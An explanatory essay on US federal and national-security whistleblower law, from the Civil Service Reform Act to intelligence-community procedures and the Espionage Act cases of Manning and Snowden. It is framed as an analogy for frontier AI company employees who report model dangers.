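# Federal and national-security whistleblower law as an analogy for frontier AI

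## How the law protects ordinary federal employees

Whistleblower law protects people who report wrongdoing or danger at work from punishment by their employer. In the United States, a long-standing body of this law covers federal employees, but it treats those who handle government secrets quite differently from the rest. That difference now matters to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff may be the first to see that a model is dangerous, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower protection as one of the key ways to make an opaque industry more transparent. During 2026, however, some of the companies' work began to come under government secrecy. Would an employee who saw a danger in that work be protected like an ordinary federal employee, like an intelligence officer,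 or less well than either?

Classified information is information that the government has formally marked confidential, secret or top secret, according to how much harm officials expect its release could do to national security. A security clearance is the government's decision that a person may receive such information. An inspector general is the official inside an agency who investigates complaints about the agency and reports to its head and to Congress.

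### The 1978 act and its repairs

For most federal employees, protection begins with the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, which banned reprisal, meaning punishment at work for a protected disclosure. A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids such punishment. The ban, in section 2302(b)(8) of title 5 of the U.S. Code, covers much more than dismissal. The personnel actions listed in *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees § 2302* include transfers, performance ratings, pay decisions, orders to undergo psychiatric testing and the enforcement of nondisclosure agreements. An agency may not enforce a nondisclosure agreement unless it contains a set statement preserving the employee's right to report to Congress, an inspector general or the Special Counsel.

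The Special Counsel heads the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates reprisal complaints and, under the U.S. Code, can petition the Merit Systems Protection Board for a stay or for corrective action. The office is unrelated to the special counsels who run criminal investigations for the Justice Department. The Board, which dates from the same reform as the office, is a tribunal of up to three members with administrative judges below them.

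The law was weak at first because employees with reprisal complaints often depended on the Special Counsel to pursue them, which it seldom did. According to *Whistleblower Protection*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, the office closed 99 percent of whistleblower complaints in fiscal 1984 without seeking corrective or disciplinary action. By 1988 it was seeking corrective action in about 5 percent of reprisal cases.

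The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 gave employees an individual right of action, which lets them take a case to the Board themselves if the Special Counsel turns their complaint down or 120 days pass without a result. The Act also lowered the employee's burden of proof. Employees had previously needed to show that the disclosure was a substantial or motivating reason for the punishment. They now need to show only that it was a "contributing factor", which courts read as any factor that tends to affect the decision in any way. The agency must then prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of ordinary civil cases.

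Suppose a manager learns on Monday that an engineer has reported a safety fault, and fires the engineer on Friday for lateness. That timing alone can establish that the report was a contributing factor in the firing. The agency then has to defend the firing, and judges consider how good its evidence of lateness is, how strong a motive the manager had to retaliate, and how the agency treated equally late engineers who had reported nothing.

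Over the next two decades, the federal appeals court that heard nearly all these cases narrowed these protections considerably. It denied protection to employees who complained to the wrongdoer, reported a problem as part of their normal duties, or passed on something already known. It also presumed that officials had acted properly unless the employee had "irrefragable" (indisputable) proof that they hadn't. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 overturned those rulings. A disclosure is now protected even if the employee made it to a supervisor or a participant in the wrongdoing, repeated known facts, had a bad motive, spoke instead of writing, or waited a long time. Substantial evidence is enough to rebut the presumption that officials acted properly. When employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing make a disclosure in the normal course of that job,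 they must also show that the agency acted in reprisal for it.

### Dangers that break no law

A disclosure qualifies if the employee reasonably believes that it is evidence of one of the following:

- a breach of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- gross waste of public money
- an abuse of authority
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

The employee can be mistaken, as long as a disinterested observer, knowing what the employee knew or could readily find out, could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Disagreement with a lawful policy is protected only if the employee reasonably believes that the policy involves something on the list.

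The last category matters most for a new technology, because a danger can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule or no rule exists yet. But the words "substantial" and "specific" exclude many complaints. According to the Senate committee report on the 1978 bill, an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who alleges that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would be protected, but an employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency does too little for the environment would not.

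Most cases fall between the two, and the appeals court explained how to weigh them in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010). Teresa Chambers, chief of the U.S. Park Police, had told the *Washington Post* that the force had too few staff to keep parks and parkways safe, and the department had fired her. The court said that a harm that would follow only under improbable conditions does not count. A harm in the near future is a more specific danger than one in the distant future, and the severity of the harm helps determine whether the danger is substantial. The court sent the case back to the Board, which ruled for Chambers in 2011.

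The court did not say how to weigh these considerations against each other, so it is hard to tell whether the law protects a warning about a small chance of an enormous disaster. An AI researcher who reported that a model had given usable help with a particular pathogen in last week's tests would be in a position similar to the reactor engineer's. A colleague who warned that some later model might escape human control would be describing a graver harm, but would have much more trouble showing that it was likely to happen soon.

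### Who may hear it

Under the statute, an employee may disclose unclassified facts to anyone, including a supervisor, a member of Congress or a newspaper, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". The Supreme Court settled the meaning of that phrase in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015).

In July 2003 the government warned of a possible al-Qaeda plot to hijack airliners, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) briefed its federal air marshals, including Robert MacLean, on it. Within days TSA sent the marshals a text message canceling overnight missions from Las Vegas. MacLean thought this was dangerous and unlawful. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save on hotel bills and that nothing could be done. MacLean then told a reporter. After the story ran, members of Congress protested, and TSA reversed the decision within a day. When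 the agency later learned that MacLean was the source, it fired him for disclosing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified material that its regulations barred employees from releasing.

The government first argued that the regulations were themselves "law". The Court rejected this because Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section and only "law" here. On the government's reading, any agency could have removed whistleblower protection by issuing a rule. The government's fallback argument was that a statute had required TSA to make those regulations. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that this statute prohibited nothing by itself, since it left the agency to decide what to withhold. The two dissenters disagreed with the majority only on this second point.

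The Court therefore ruled for MacLean and upheld the general principle that an agency cannot silence its staff by regulation alone. It added that if such disclosures were too dangerous to allow, Congress could forbid them by statute or the president could require secrecy by executive order, a qualification that matters for any newly sensitive field.

Classification rests on such an executive order, and it sharply limits who may receive a disclosure. An employee may take classified information to the Special Counsel, to an agency's inspector general, or to an official whom the agency head has designated for the purpose, but not to the press. An employee who takes it to Congress is protected only if it reveals no intelligence sources or methods and was classified by the head of an agency outside the intelligence community (the 18 government bodies that do intelligence work).

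Protection also depends on the employer. Section 2302 excludes the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and four other intelligence bodies, and it lets the president exclude any other unit that mainly does foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Intelligence staff got a separate reporting procedure in 1998, and a 2012 presidential directive gave them their first specific protection against reprisal (DeVine, 2024, *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*). Employees whom the section covers are still less protected if they need a security clearance, because under *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Board cannot review the merits of a decision to revoke one.

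The First Amendment supplements the statutes. Since *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), courts have weighed a public employee's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the employer's interest in running an efficient service. *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed that protection from anything employees say as part of their official duties, and many people report dangers as part of those duties.

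### How often employees win

Federal whistleblowers very rarely win a finding of reprisal. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Annual Performance Report for FY 2025* (2026) gives the outcomes of claims that administrative judges decided in the year to September 2025. It separates individual rights of action from direct appeals, in which an employee challenges a dismissal, demotion or long suspension and raises reprisal as a defense.

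| Outcome of the reprisal claim | Individual right of action | Direct appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reprisal found | 6 | 0 |
| Agency would have done the same anyway | 49 | 25 |
| No protected disclosure | 28 | 15 |
| Disclosure not a contributing factor | 24 | 10 |
| No personnel action | 7 | – |
| Claim withdrawn or not decided | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 118 | 57 |

That is 6 successes in 175, or about 3 percent. The second row is surprising. In 80 of these cases the employee proved everything the law required of them, but in 74 of the 80 the agency then met the "clear and convincing" standard, which is supposed to be demanding. Perhaps judges apply the standard more leniently than its wording suggests. Or perhaps agencies settle the cases they expect to lose, so most of the cases that reach a judge involve employees who did blow the whistle but also had a real disciplinary problem. The totals don't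 show which explanation is right.

Employees more often get relief by settling than by winning a ruling. Of 867 appeals that included a claim of reprisal for a disclosure, 145 ended in a settlement, and agencies often settle earlier, while the Special Counsel is investigating. An employee can also lose the reprisal claim but get a dismissal reversed on other grounds. The 3 percent figure therefore understates how many employees obtain some relief, though a settlement is not a ruling that the employee was right.

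### The enforcers since 2025

Congress meant the Special Counsel to be independent, and the law allowed the president to remove the officeholder only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". On February 7, 2025, the White House dismissed Special Counsel Hampton Dellinger without giving a reason, according to Nextgov's *Official who safeguards whistleblowers drops lawsuit protesting his firing by Trump* (2025). Dellinger sued, but dropped the case in March after an appeals court let the removal take effect while the case continued. In the parting *Statement by Hampton Dellinger* (2025), he warned that someone beholden to the president would now run the office.

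The Supreme Court has since undercut the legal basis for that independence. On June 29, 2026, it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not protect the heads of agencies that exercise executive power from dismissal at will. The law firm Sidley analyzes the ruling in *The End of the Independent Agency*. A day later the justices declined to hear a fired Board member's case, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*, leaving that dismissal in place too. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel again has a confirmed head, Charles Baldis, whose appointment it announced on August 7 in *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026). Baldis had worked there since April 2025 and before that for Senator Chuck Grassley, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026).

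Presidential appointees can still cause trouble for presidents. Henry Kerner, Special Counsel during Donald Trump's first term, accused 13 of the president's senior aides of illegal campaigning. But at that time the law still restricted the president's power to remove him.

Kerner is now acting chairman of the Board, which needs two members for a quorum. It had no quorum from 2017 to 2022, or from April 10 to October 27, 2025, after Trump fired the member Cathy Harris. Administrative judges kept ruling during these periods, but no one could decide petitions for review of their rulings, and about 1,037 cases were waiting at the end of September 2025. The Board received 20,335 new appeals that fiscal year, four times the usual number.

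A second member, James Woodruff, restored the quorum, but the Board loses it again whenever either member is recused. The administrative judge's decision then stands by default. This had happened in about 40 percent of employees' petitions by April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Stymied as Civil Service Board Punts Complaints* (2026). Kerner made more than 100 of the recusals, nearly all in whistleblower cases, because Kerner steps aside from any matter that passed through the Special Counsel's office during Kerner's earlier job there. Whistleblowers are therefore currently the group most likely to go without a second hearing. The Board's spokesman blamed a backlog and said the rate would fall.

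The Board's jurisdiction is also shrinking. In March 2026, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board ruled in its *Opinion and Order* on two dismissed immigration judges that it has no jurisdiction when the attorney general removes such officers under the president's constitutional powers. In July, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, finalized rules that move several types of appeal from the Board to itself (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*).

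A new job category may be the larger change for whistleblowers. Section 2302 does not cover positions excepted from the competitive service for their "policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", an exception that long applied mainly to political appointees. In January 2025 Trump ordered the creation of Schedule Policy/Career, which extends the exception to career staff whose work influences policy. The Office of Personnel Management estimated that about 50,000 positions would move to the new schedule, and it completed the necessary rules in February 2026. Employees in those positions lose the statutory ban on reprisal, so they can no longer take reprisal complaints to the Special Counsel or the Board. Their agencies must instead write and enforce internal rules against reprisal, which means that employees who allege retaliation have to complain to the agency they are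 accusing.

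## How people with access to secrets can report wrongdoing

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave intelligence officers a legal way to report wrongdoing to Congress, but it didn't prohibit retaliation against those who used it. Congress and President Barack Obama have since added protections one at a time, though officials in the executive branch still make nearly all the important decisions.

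### The 1998 procedure

The act is open to employees of the intelligence community and to contractor employees who work for it. They need an "urgent concern", which DeVine sets out in three forms:

- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in a federal intelligence activity, provided that it is a matter of national security and more than a difference of opinion about policy
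- a false statement to Congress, or a willful withholding from it, about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity
- reprisal, or a threat of it, for reporting an urgent concern

This list is narrower than the civil-service one. A danger to the public qualifies under the first heading only if it concerns the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity, so a hazard in a private company's product would usually fall outside that heading.

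The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The employee takes the complaint to the inspector general of their own agency or, since 2010, to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, who covers all 18 bodies.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and, if it does, to send it to the head of the agency. For the community-wide inspector general, that means the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 bodies.
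3. The agency head has 7 days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or does not pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. The employee must first notify the agency head through the inspector general, and must follow the head's directions on how to make contact securely.

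In the meantime, the employee may tell committee members that they have filed a complaint and when they filed it, but not what it contains. No court can review how officials handle the complaint.

Just Security's *SSCI Could Shake Up the Intelligence Community’s Whistleblowing System* identified two weak points in the direct route in 2021. Employees can use the route when the inspector general fails to act, but not when the agency head fails to act. They must also first alert the agency they are complaining about.

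### What later measures added

A 2010 law created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and banned reprisal for complaints to that office, but it didn't specify how the ban would be enforced. President Obama went further on October 10, 2012, when he issued Presidential Policy Directive 19 (PPD-19). It prohibited reprisal against intelligence employees who report a breach of law, gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger. The protection applied to reports made to a supervisor in the employee's chain of command, the agency head, an inspector general or the Director of National Intelligence, but not to Congress. *Obama Issues Directive on Intelligence Community Whistleblowers* (Aftergood, 2012) points out that it didn't cover disclosures to the press either. The ban on reprisal covered decisions about security clearances as well as ordinary personnel actions.

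Under PPD-19, an employee who alleges reprisal first goes to the agency's own inspector general, who can recommend a remedy. The agency head must "carefully consider" the recommendation but may decline it. The employee can then ask the community-wide inspector general to convene an external panel of three inspectors general, but that request may be refused. If the panel meets, it has 180 days to reach a view, and the agency head may decline its recommendation too. An analyst demoted for reporting illegal surveillance could therefore win both reviews and stay demoted. Aftergood quoted advocates who welcomed the directive, but one of them called it no substitute for permanent rights with outside enforcement.

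Intelligence Community Directive 120 (ICD-120), first signed in 2014, set the rules for carrying out PPD-19. It protected the security clearances of contractor employees and service members, but not their jobs.

Title VI of the intelligence authorization act for 2014 put most of this into statute, so a later president could not simply withdraw it. It also added the intelligence committees and their members as recipients of disclosures. The 2014 law appears to protect an employee who goes straight to a committee member without following the 1998 procedure. Just Security describes the two as contradictory, so a cautious employee would have to assume that the stricter 1998 procedure applies.

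Contractor employees could use the 1998 procedure from the start, but they had no statutory protection of their own from reprisal until January 2018. Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, cited that gap in 2013. The 2018 law, through section 3234(c) of title 50, now forbids agencies and contractors to punish these employees for a protected disclosure. It also covers retaliatory decisions about their security clearances. These contractor rules matter for AI companies because they are the part of the intelligence regime most likely to apply to a private employee.

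Congress made the last major changes in 2022, when it wrote the external panels into statute and gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It made the second change because of a dispute over a complaint in 2019.

### Why the clearance matters most

Nearly every intelligence job requires a clearance. An agency that revokes an employee's clearance doesn't need to fire them for misconduct, because they can no longer legally do the work or, in many cases, enter the building. Other agencies and contractors will see the revocation when the person applies for a job, so someone who has spent twenty years in signals intelligence may have few employers left.

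Judges rarely intervene in clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan worked at a submarine refit base in Washington State where every job required a clearance. The Navy denied him one because of past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him for lacking it. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the Merit Systems Protection Board could check whether the Navy had followed the required procedure, but not whether its judgment about Egan was sound. The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about what a person might do, and that outsiders are badly placed to second-guess it. Nobody has a right to a clearance, and officials are supposed to resolve doubts in favor of security. Making the agency prove its case to a tribunal would reverse that presumption.

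The Court added that Congress could provide otherwise, and in Title VI Congress did so only in part. The law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance in reprisal, requires an appeal process inside the executive branch, and lets employees keep their employment status during the appeal where practicable. But DeVine notes that it allows neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit. The agency also has a lower burden of proof than in a civil-service case, since it need only show that it would more likely than not have made the same decision anyway. In 2021 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to raise this to the "clear and convincing" standard, according to Just Security, but DeVine's 2024 account still gives the lower one.

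Constitutional claims are a partial exception. In *Webster v. Doe*, also from 1988, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue them, but few reprisal cases fall within this exception.

### The Ukraine complaint, 2019

On July 25, 2019, President Donald Trump spoke by phone with Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An intelligence employee heard from colleagues that Trump had pressed Zelensky to investigate Joe Biden, then a candidate for president. On August 12, the employee filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. Atkinson had 14 days to review it. On August 26, the last day, he found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to the acting Director of National Intelligence, Joseph Maguire.

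Maguire had until September 2 to pass the complaint on. Instead he consulted the White House Counsel's Office, which replied that executive privilege, the president's power to withhold certain communications from Congress, covered much of it. On September 3 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president is not a member of the intelligence community and the call was not an intelligence activity, and that Maguire therefore had no duty to forward it.

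The procedure stopped there. Atkinson had done everything the act required, so the employee could not use the direct route, and no judge could order Maguire to comply. The complaint moved forward again because the 2010 law separately requires the inspector general to notify the committees of any dispute with the director that the two cannot resolve. On September 9 Atkinson told the House committee that a complaint existed, without describing it. The committee issued a subpoena, and newspapers reported what the complaint was about. On September 25 the White House released its record of the call, and Maguire sent the complaint to Congress, 44 days after the employee filed it.

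The following month, more than 70 inspectors general wrote to the Office of Legal Counsel that the law gave no one the power to second-guess their determinations. Congress agreed with them in 2022 and enacted the "sole authority" rule.

The government has since reopened the argument. In April 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*, which accused Atkinson of misusing the process. According to the release, Atkinson interviewed only four people and never asked for the record of the call, while the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of the call and had not told investigators about an earlier contact with Democratic committee staff. The last point counts against the complainant's candor. The others are weaker, since Atkinson had two weeks under the act to judge whether the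 complaint appeared credible, and the White House's own record showed Trump asking Zelensky to look into Biden.

Two days later the office sent the Justice Department a criminal referral, according to the Washington Examiner's *ODNI files criminal referrals for ex-inspector general and whistleblower* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the referral appeared to be retaliation for whistleblowing itself, in a release from his office, *Warner Statement on Gabbard’s Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). A referral is only a request to investigate, but none of the reprisal laws described above deals with an employee who faces possible prosecution almost seven years after using the official channel.

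### The complaint about the director, 2025

The next complaint to become a public dispute concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime to the Justice Department. The fullest chronology is in a letter from the complainant's lawyers at Whistleblower Aid (2026). The letter gives one side's account, though it quotes the inspector general at length.

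The employee completed the complaint on May 21, 2025. On June 4 the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would amount to an urgent concern if true, but could not determine whether they were credible. This allowed the employee to go directly to the committees. On June 6 the employee gave notice of plans to do so and asked for the director's security guidance, but none came. On June 9 Johnson received new evidence and decided that the first allegation did not appear credible. According to the lawyers, nobody told the employee about this decision until February 2026. The decision did not affect the employee's right to approach the committees, and the inspector general's office kept asking for the guidance at least once a month.

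The complaint reached Congress in early February 2026, more than eight months after the employee completed it. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, had a heavily redacted copy delivered by hand to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees). They could read it but had to give it back. Fox said he would not have called the matter urgent but had to respect Johnson's decision.

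Accounts of the delay differ. Fox blamed the complexity of the material, the October government shutdown and the change of inspector general, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her that guidance was outstanding. *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*, from the advocacy group Freedom of the Press Foundation, credits a series of front-page articles for the release. But Fox started work on the transmission in October, before those articles appeared, so press coverage may have sped up the release without causing it.

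The complaint itself may have been weak. Klepper (2026) reported in *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* that the Republican chairmen of both committees rejected it, and that Senator Tom Cotton called it another effort by the president's critics to undermine policies they dislike. Warner replied that the law had required delivery within 21 days. The text of the law makes that doubtful, because the 14-day and 7-day limits add up to a deadline for delivery to Congress only if the inspector general finds the complaint credible, and Johnson had not found this one credible.

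The complainant has a stronger argument about the direct route, which exists for complaints that an inspector general doubts. Gabbard's office argued that the law sets no deadline for security guidance, and the complainant's lawyers conceded that this might be "technically correct". On February 24, Warner and Representative Jim Himes wrote in a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) that the complainant still had no guidance. They added that the administration had cited executive privilege to withhold the underlying intelligence report. The 2022 reform had worked as intended, in that nobody overruled the inspector general, but the delay had moved to the issuing of security guidance, which had no time limit and was controlled by the subject of the complaint.

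### How reprisal complaints turn out

Few figures exist on how intelligence employees fare when they allege reprisal. Some come from a review that the intelligence community inspector general's office never published. Kevin Poulsen reported in the Daily Beast in 2018 that the review covered 190 reprisal cases at six agencies, and that the agencies had found for the employee in one case, which took 742 days.

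One success in 190 complaints is about half of one percent, compared with roughly 3 percent for the civil-service claims that judges decided in fiscal 2025. The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The judges' cases had already survived some screening, while the 190 probably included many weak complaints, and neither count includes informal settlements. Still, it is hard to attribute so low a rate to weak complaints alone when the agencies were judging their own conduct.

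In a broader count published in 2020, GAO found that six intelligence inspectors general had received 5,794 complaints of all kinds in the two years to September 2018 and opened 960 investigations. The 87 investigations still open in August 2019 had been running for an average of 589 days, long enough that an employee without a clearance might well have found other work.

### Secrecy agreements

People who receive classified information also sign contracts about it. At the NSA, signers take on a lifetime duty to protect the information and to submit anything they intend to publish to the agency for review. They also need approval to confirm or deny information about the NSA that is already public.

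The Supreme Court upheld this kind of duty in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without first submitting it to the agency. The government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information, but the Court ruled six to three, without oral argument, that Snepp had violated a position of trust and must hand over all the book's earnings. The agency was entitled to decide for itself whether the manuscript was safe. A former employee who wants to describe a danger publicly must therefore first show the agency the text, even if every fact in it is unclassified.

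Nondisclosure agreements must not override whistleblower rights. Section 2302, which requires agreements to include a statement of those rights, does not cover the NSA, but Congress has for decades used its spending laws to impose the same requirement on the agency. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of NSA's Implementation of Whistleblower Protection Provisions in Nondisclosure Agreements* (2026) examined whether the agency complied. The NSA couldn't produce a list of its own agreements, so the evaluators searched for them and found five. Four did not mention whistleblower protection, and the wording in the fifth did not meet the current requirement. The template for the electronic forms that staff acknowledge before entering especially restricted programs also lacked the statement.

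The practical harm is probably modest, because new NSA employees also sign two government-wide forms that do contain the statement, and they take whistleblower training every year. But people see the electronic forms just before they learn a program's secrets, and someone who reads only those forms could reasonably conclude that reporting is forbidden. The NSA accepted all three of the evaluators' recommendations.

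The government may soon extend nondisclosure agreements beyond classified work. On May 27, 2026, the Office of Personnel Management proposed a standard agreement that any agency could require its staff to sign. It would cover nonpublic material about "internal agency operations, personnel matters, procurement processes" and sensitive deliberations, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. FedManager's *House Democrats Move to Block Federal Worker NDA Restrictions* reports that it would bind employees until five years after they leave. According to Tully Rinckey's *How Proposed Government Employee Non-Disclosure Agreement Could Impact Federal Worker Rights*, the office says the agreement records obligations employees already have and still allows lawful disclosures.

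The proposal drew more than 30,000 comments, according to *Lawmakers, unions and civil society groups urge withdrawal of governmentwide NDA plan* (Wagner, 2026). Protect Democracy (2026) argued that employees would censor themselves rather than risk the penalties. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, objected that the draft preserves the right to go to Congress and inspectors general but omits the Office of Special Counsel, Whistleblower Network News reported. In August two House Democrats introduced the Federal Worker Protection Act in response. It would require a statement of rights in every agency nondisclosure agreement and let whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplines them for breaking such an agreement, according to Government Executive's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026).

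### Closed channels or courts

The government's case for keeping all this inside closed channels is that a single mistake can do serious harm. An employee who sees one part of an operation may not know which detail would expose a source. Fox wrote that the 2025 complaint drew on the most sensitive intelligence his office had ever received in an urgent-concern case, the kind that agencies normally brief orally to eight members of Congress. A lawsuit would reveal secrets to judges, clerks and opposing lawyers. It could also let an employee keep access to secrets during years of litigation, even when the agency has good reason to distrust them.

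Critics reply that other federal employees can take a reprisal case to an independent tribunal, while intelligence employees, who may have more serious things to report, depend on the agencies they accuse. Courts already handle secrets under a 1980 statute that sets out how judges should deal with classified evidence in criminal trials. The government also has its own reasons to care whether employees trust the official channel. DeVine points out that those who trust it are more likely to use it, and those who don't may stay silent or leak.

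The government's argument is strongest on the question in *Egan*, whether a particular person can be trusted with secrets, and much weaker on deadlines. A judge does not need to read an intelligence report to see that a director has gone eight months without telling an employee how to contact a committee. Yet *Egan* and Title VI largely keep judges from reviewing clearance decisions, and the 1998 act largely keeps them from reviewing how officials handle a complaint. When the complainant's lawyers threatened in February 2026 to sue for that guidance, they risked having to persuade a court that a ban on reviewing officials' actions does not cover their failure to act.

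Congress could also fix the deadline problem without involving the courts. The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2021 bill would have let employees go directly to Congress if security guidance was missing or inadequate. It would also have placed security officers in the offices of inspectors general to advise employees on what they could disclose. The committee approved the bill unanimously, but the law Congress passed in 2022 kept the director's control over the guidance.

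## Manning, Snowden and disclosure to the press

A federal employee may lawfully tell a newspaper about most unclassified wrongdoing, but an employee who gives a reporter classified information loses whistleblower protection and risks prison. Prosecutors usually rely on the Espionage Act of 1917, which they have used against spies and against people who said they wanted to inform the public, most famously Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden.

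### What the government has to prove

Section 793 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, covers documents and information "relating to the national defense" and does not mention classification. Someone who lawfully holds such material commits a crime by willfully passing it to a person "not entitled to receive it", and each count carries up to ten years in prison. If the charge concerns information rather than a document, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help any foreign nation.

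The Supreme Court read "national defense" broadly in *Gorin v. United States* (1941). *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a report for Congress, describes the limits that later courts added. The government must have held the information closely, and its disclosure must be at least potentially damaging. A classification marking is strong evidence of both but does not prove either. In theory, an unclassified document could fall under section 793, and a jury could acquit someone who leaked a classified memo that was merely embarrassing. In practice, courts tend to accept the government's claim that disclosure would cause harm.

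A good motive is no defense, because "willfully" generally means that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, not that they intended harm. A clerk who gives a reporter a secret memo proving that officials lied to Congress therefore commits the same offense as one who sells the reporter the memo. Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, gave satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to *Jane's Defence Weekly* in 1984. He argued that the pictures would alert the public to the Soviet threat and build support for a larger defense budget, but the appeals court upheld his conviction. In 2006 a trial judge required proof of a "bad faith purpose" in a case against two lobbyists, but later courts declined to follow that reading. According to Mulligan and Elsea, no one has ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified a leak.

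Section 798 is narrower but in some ways stricter. It protects classified information about codes and communications intelligence, which make up most of the NSA's work. Mulligan and Elsea say that a disclosure must also harm the United States, or help a foreign government to U.S. detriment, to violate the section. But the wording in the U.S. Code more naturally applies that condition to "using" the information than to giving it to an unauthorized person. The section does let people supply information to a congressional committee "upon lawful demand", but that is little help to an employee whom no committee has asked.

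Only one person in the twentieth century was convicted under the Espionage Act for giving information to the press, but such prosecutions have since become routine, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*.

### Manning

In 2010 Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Baghdad, gave WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, about 250,000 State Department cables and several hundred thousand field reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. She also gave it a video of an American helicopter crew firing on a van that had stopped to help wounded people. According to *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014), the field reports showed that more civilians had died in Iraq than the Pentagon had publicly reported. They also showed that American forces knew Iraqi security services were torturing prisoners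 and did not consistently try to stop it. The cables mostly exposed possible wrongdoing by other governments.

The Army tried Manning by court-martial, where prosecutors can bring Espionage Act charges through military law. The most serious charge was aiding the enemy, which can carry the death penalty, though prosecutors did not seek it. They argued that Manning knew al-Qaeda would read whatever WikiLeaks published. If that argument had succeeded, a soldier who leaked to any newspaper that publishes online might have faced the same charge.

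Manning pleaded guilty to ten charges and fought the rest. Before the trial the judge, Colonel Denise Lind, ruled that the defense could use Manning's motives only at sentencing, or to show that she did not know the enemy would receive the material. In July 2013 Lind acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her on nearly all the other charges, and the following month sentenced her to 35 years. It was then the longest sentence for a leak to the press; Morison had received two years. President Obama commuted the sentence in January 2017 but left the conviction in place. Manning left prison that May after seven years in custody.

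Officials first claimed more harm than their later evidence supported. Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2010 that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands. Benkler contrasts such claims with a more muted letter that Defense Secretary Robert Gates later sent to Congress. At the sentencing hearing, Robert Carr, the general who had led the Pentagon's damage review, could not identify anyone who had been killed because their name appeared in the files. But some of the files did name Afghans who had helped American forces, which put them at real risk.

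### Snowden, and whether he had a channel

Snowden worked for an NSA contractor in Hawaii. In June 2013 the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* began publishing stories based on documents he had given to journalists. The first revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Later stories described the collection of internet communications, an effort to weaken encryption standards, the rulings of the secret surveillance court, and operations to break into particular computers abroad.

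Prosecutors charged Snowden under sections 793 and 798 and with theft of government property. He was in Hong Kong by then and went on to Russia, which gave him citizenship in 2022. The case has not gone to trial, so his arguments remain untested.

Snowden told the European Parliament in 2014 that he had raised his concerns with more than ten officials and that, as a contractor employee, he had no legal protection. The NSA said it had found only one relevant email, from April 2013. In it, Snowden asked the agency's lawyers whether an executive order could override a statute, but he did not complain about any program.

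The House Intelligence Committee sided with the agency in a bipartisan review in September 2016, finding no evidence that Snowden had officially tried to raise concerns with an oversight body. The committee said he could have come to it, as other contractor employees did, and that the laws of the time would have protected him.

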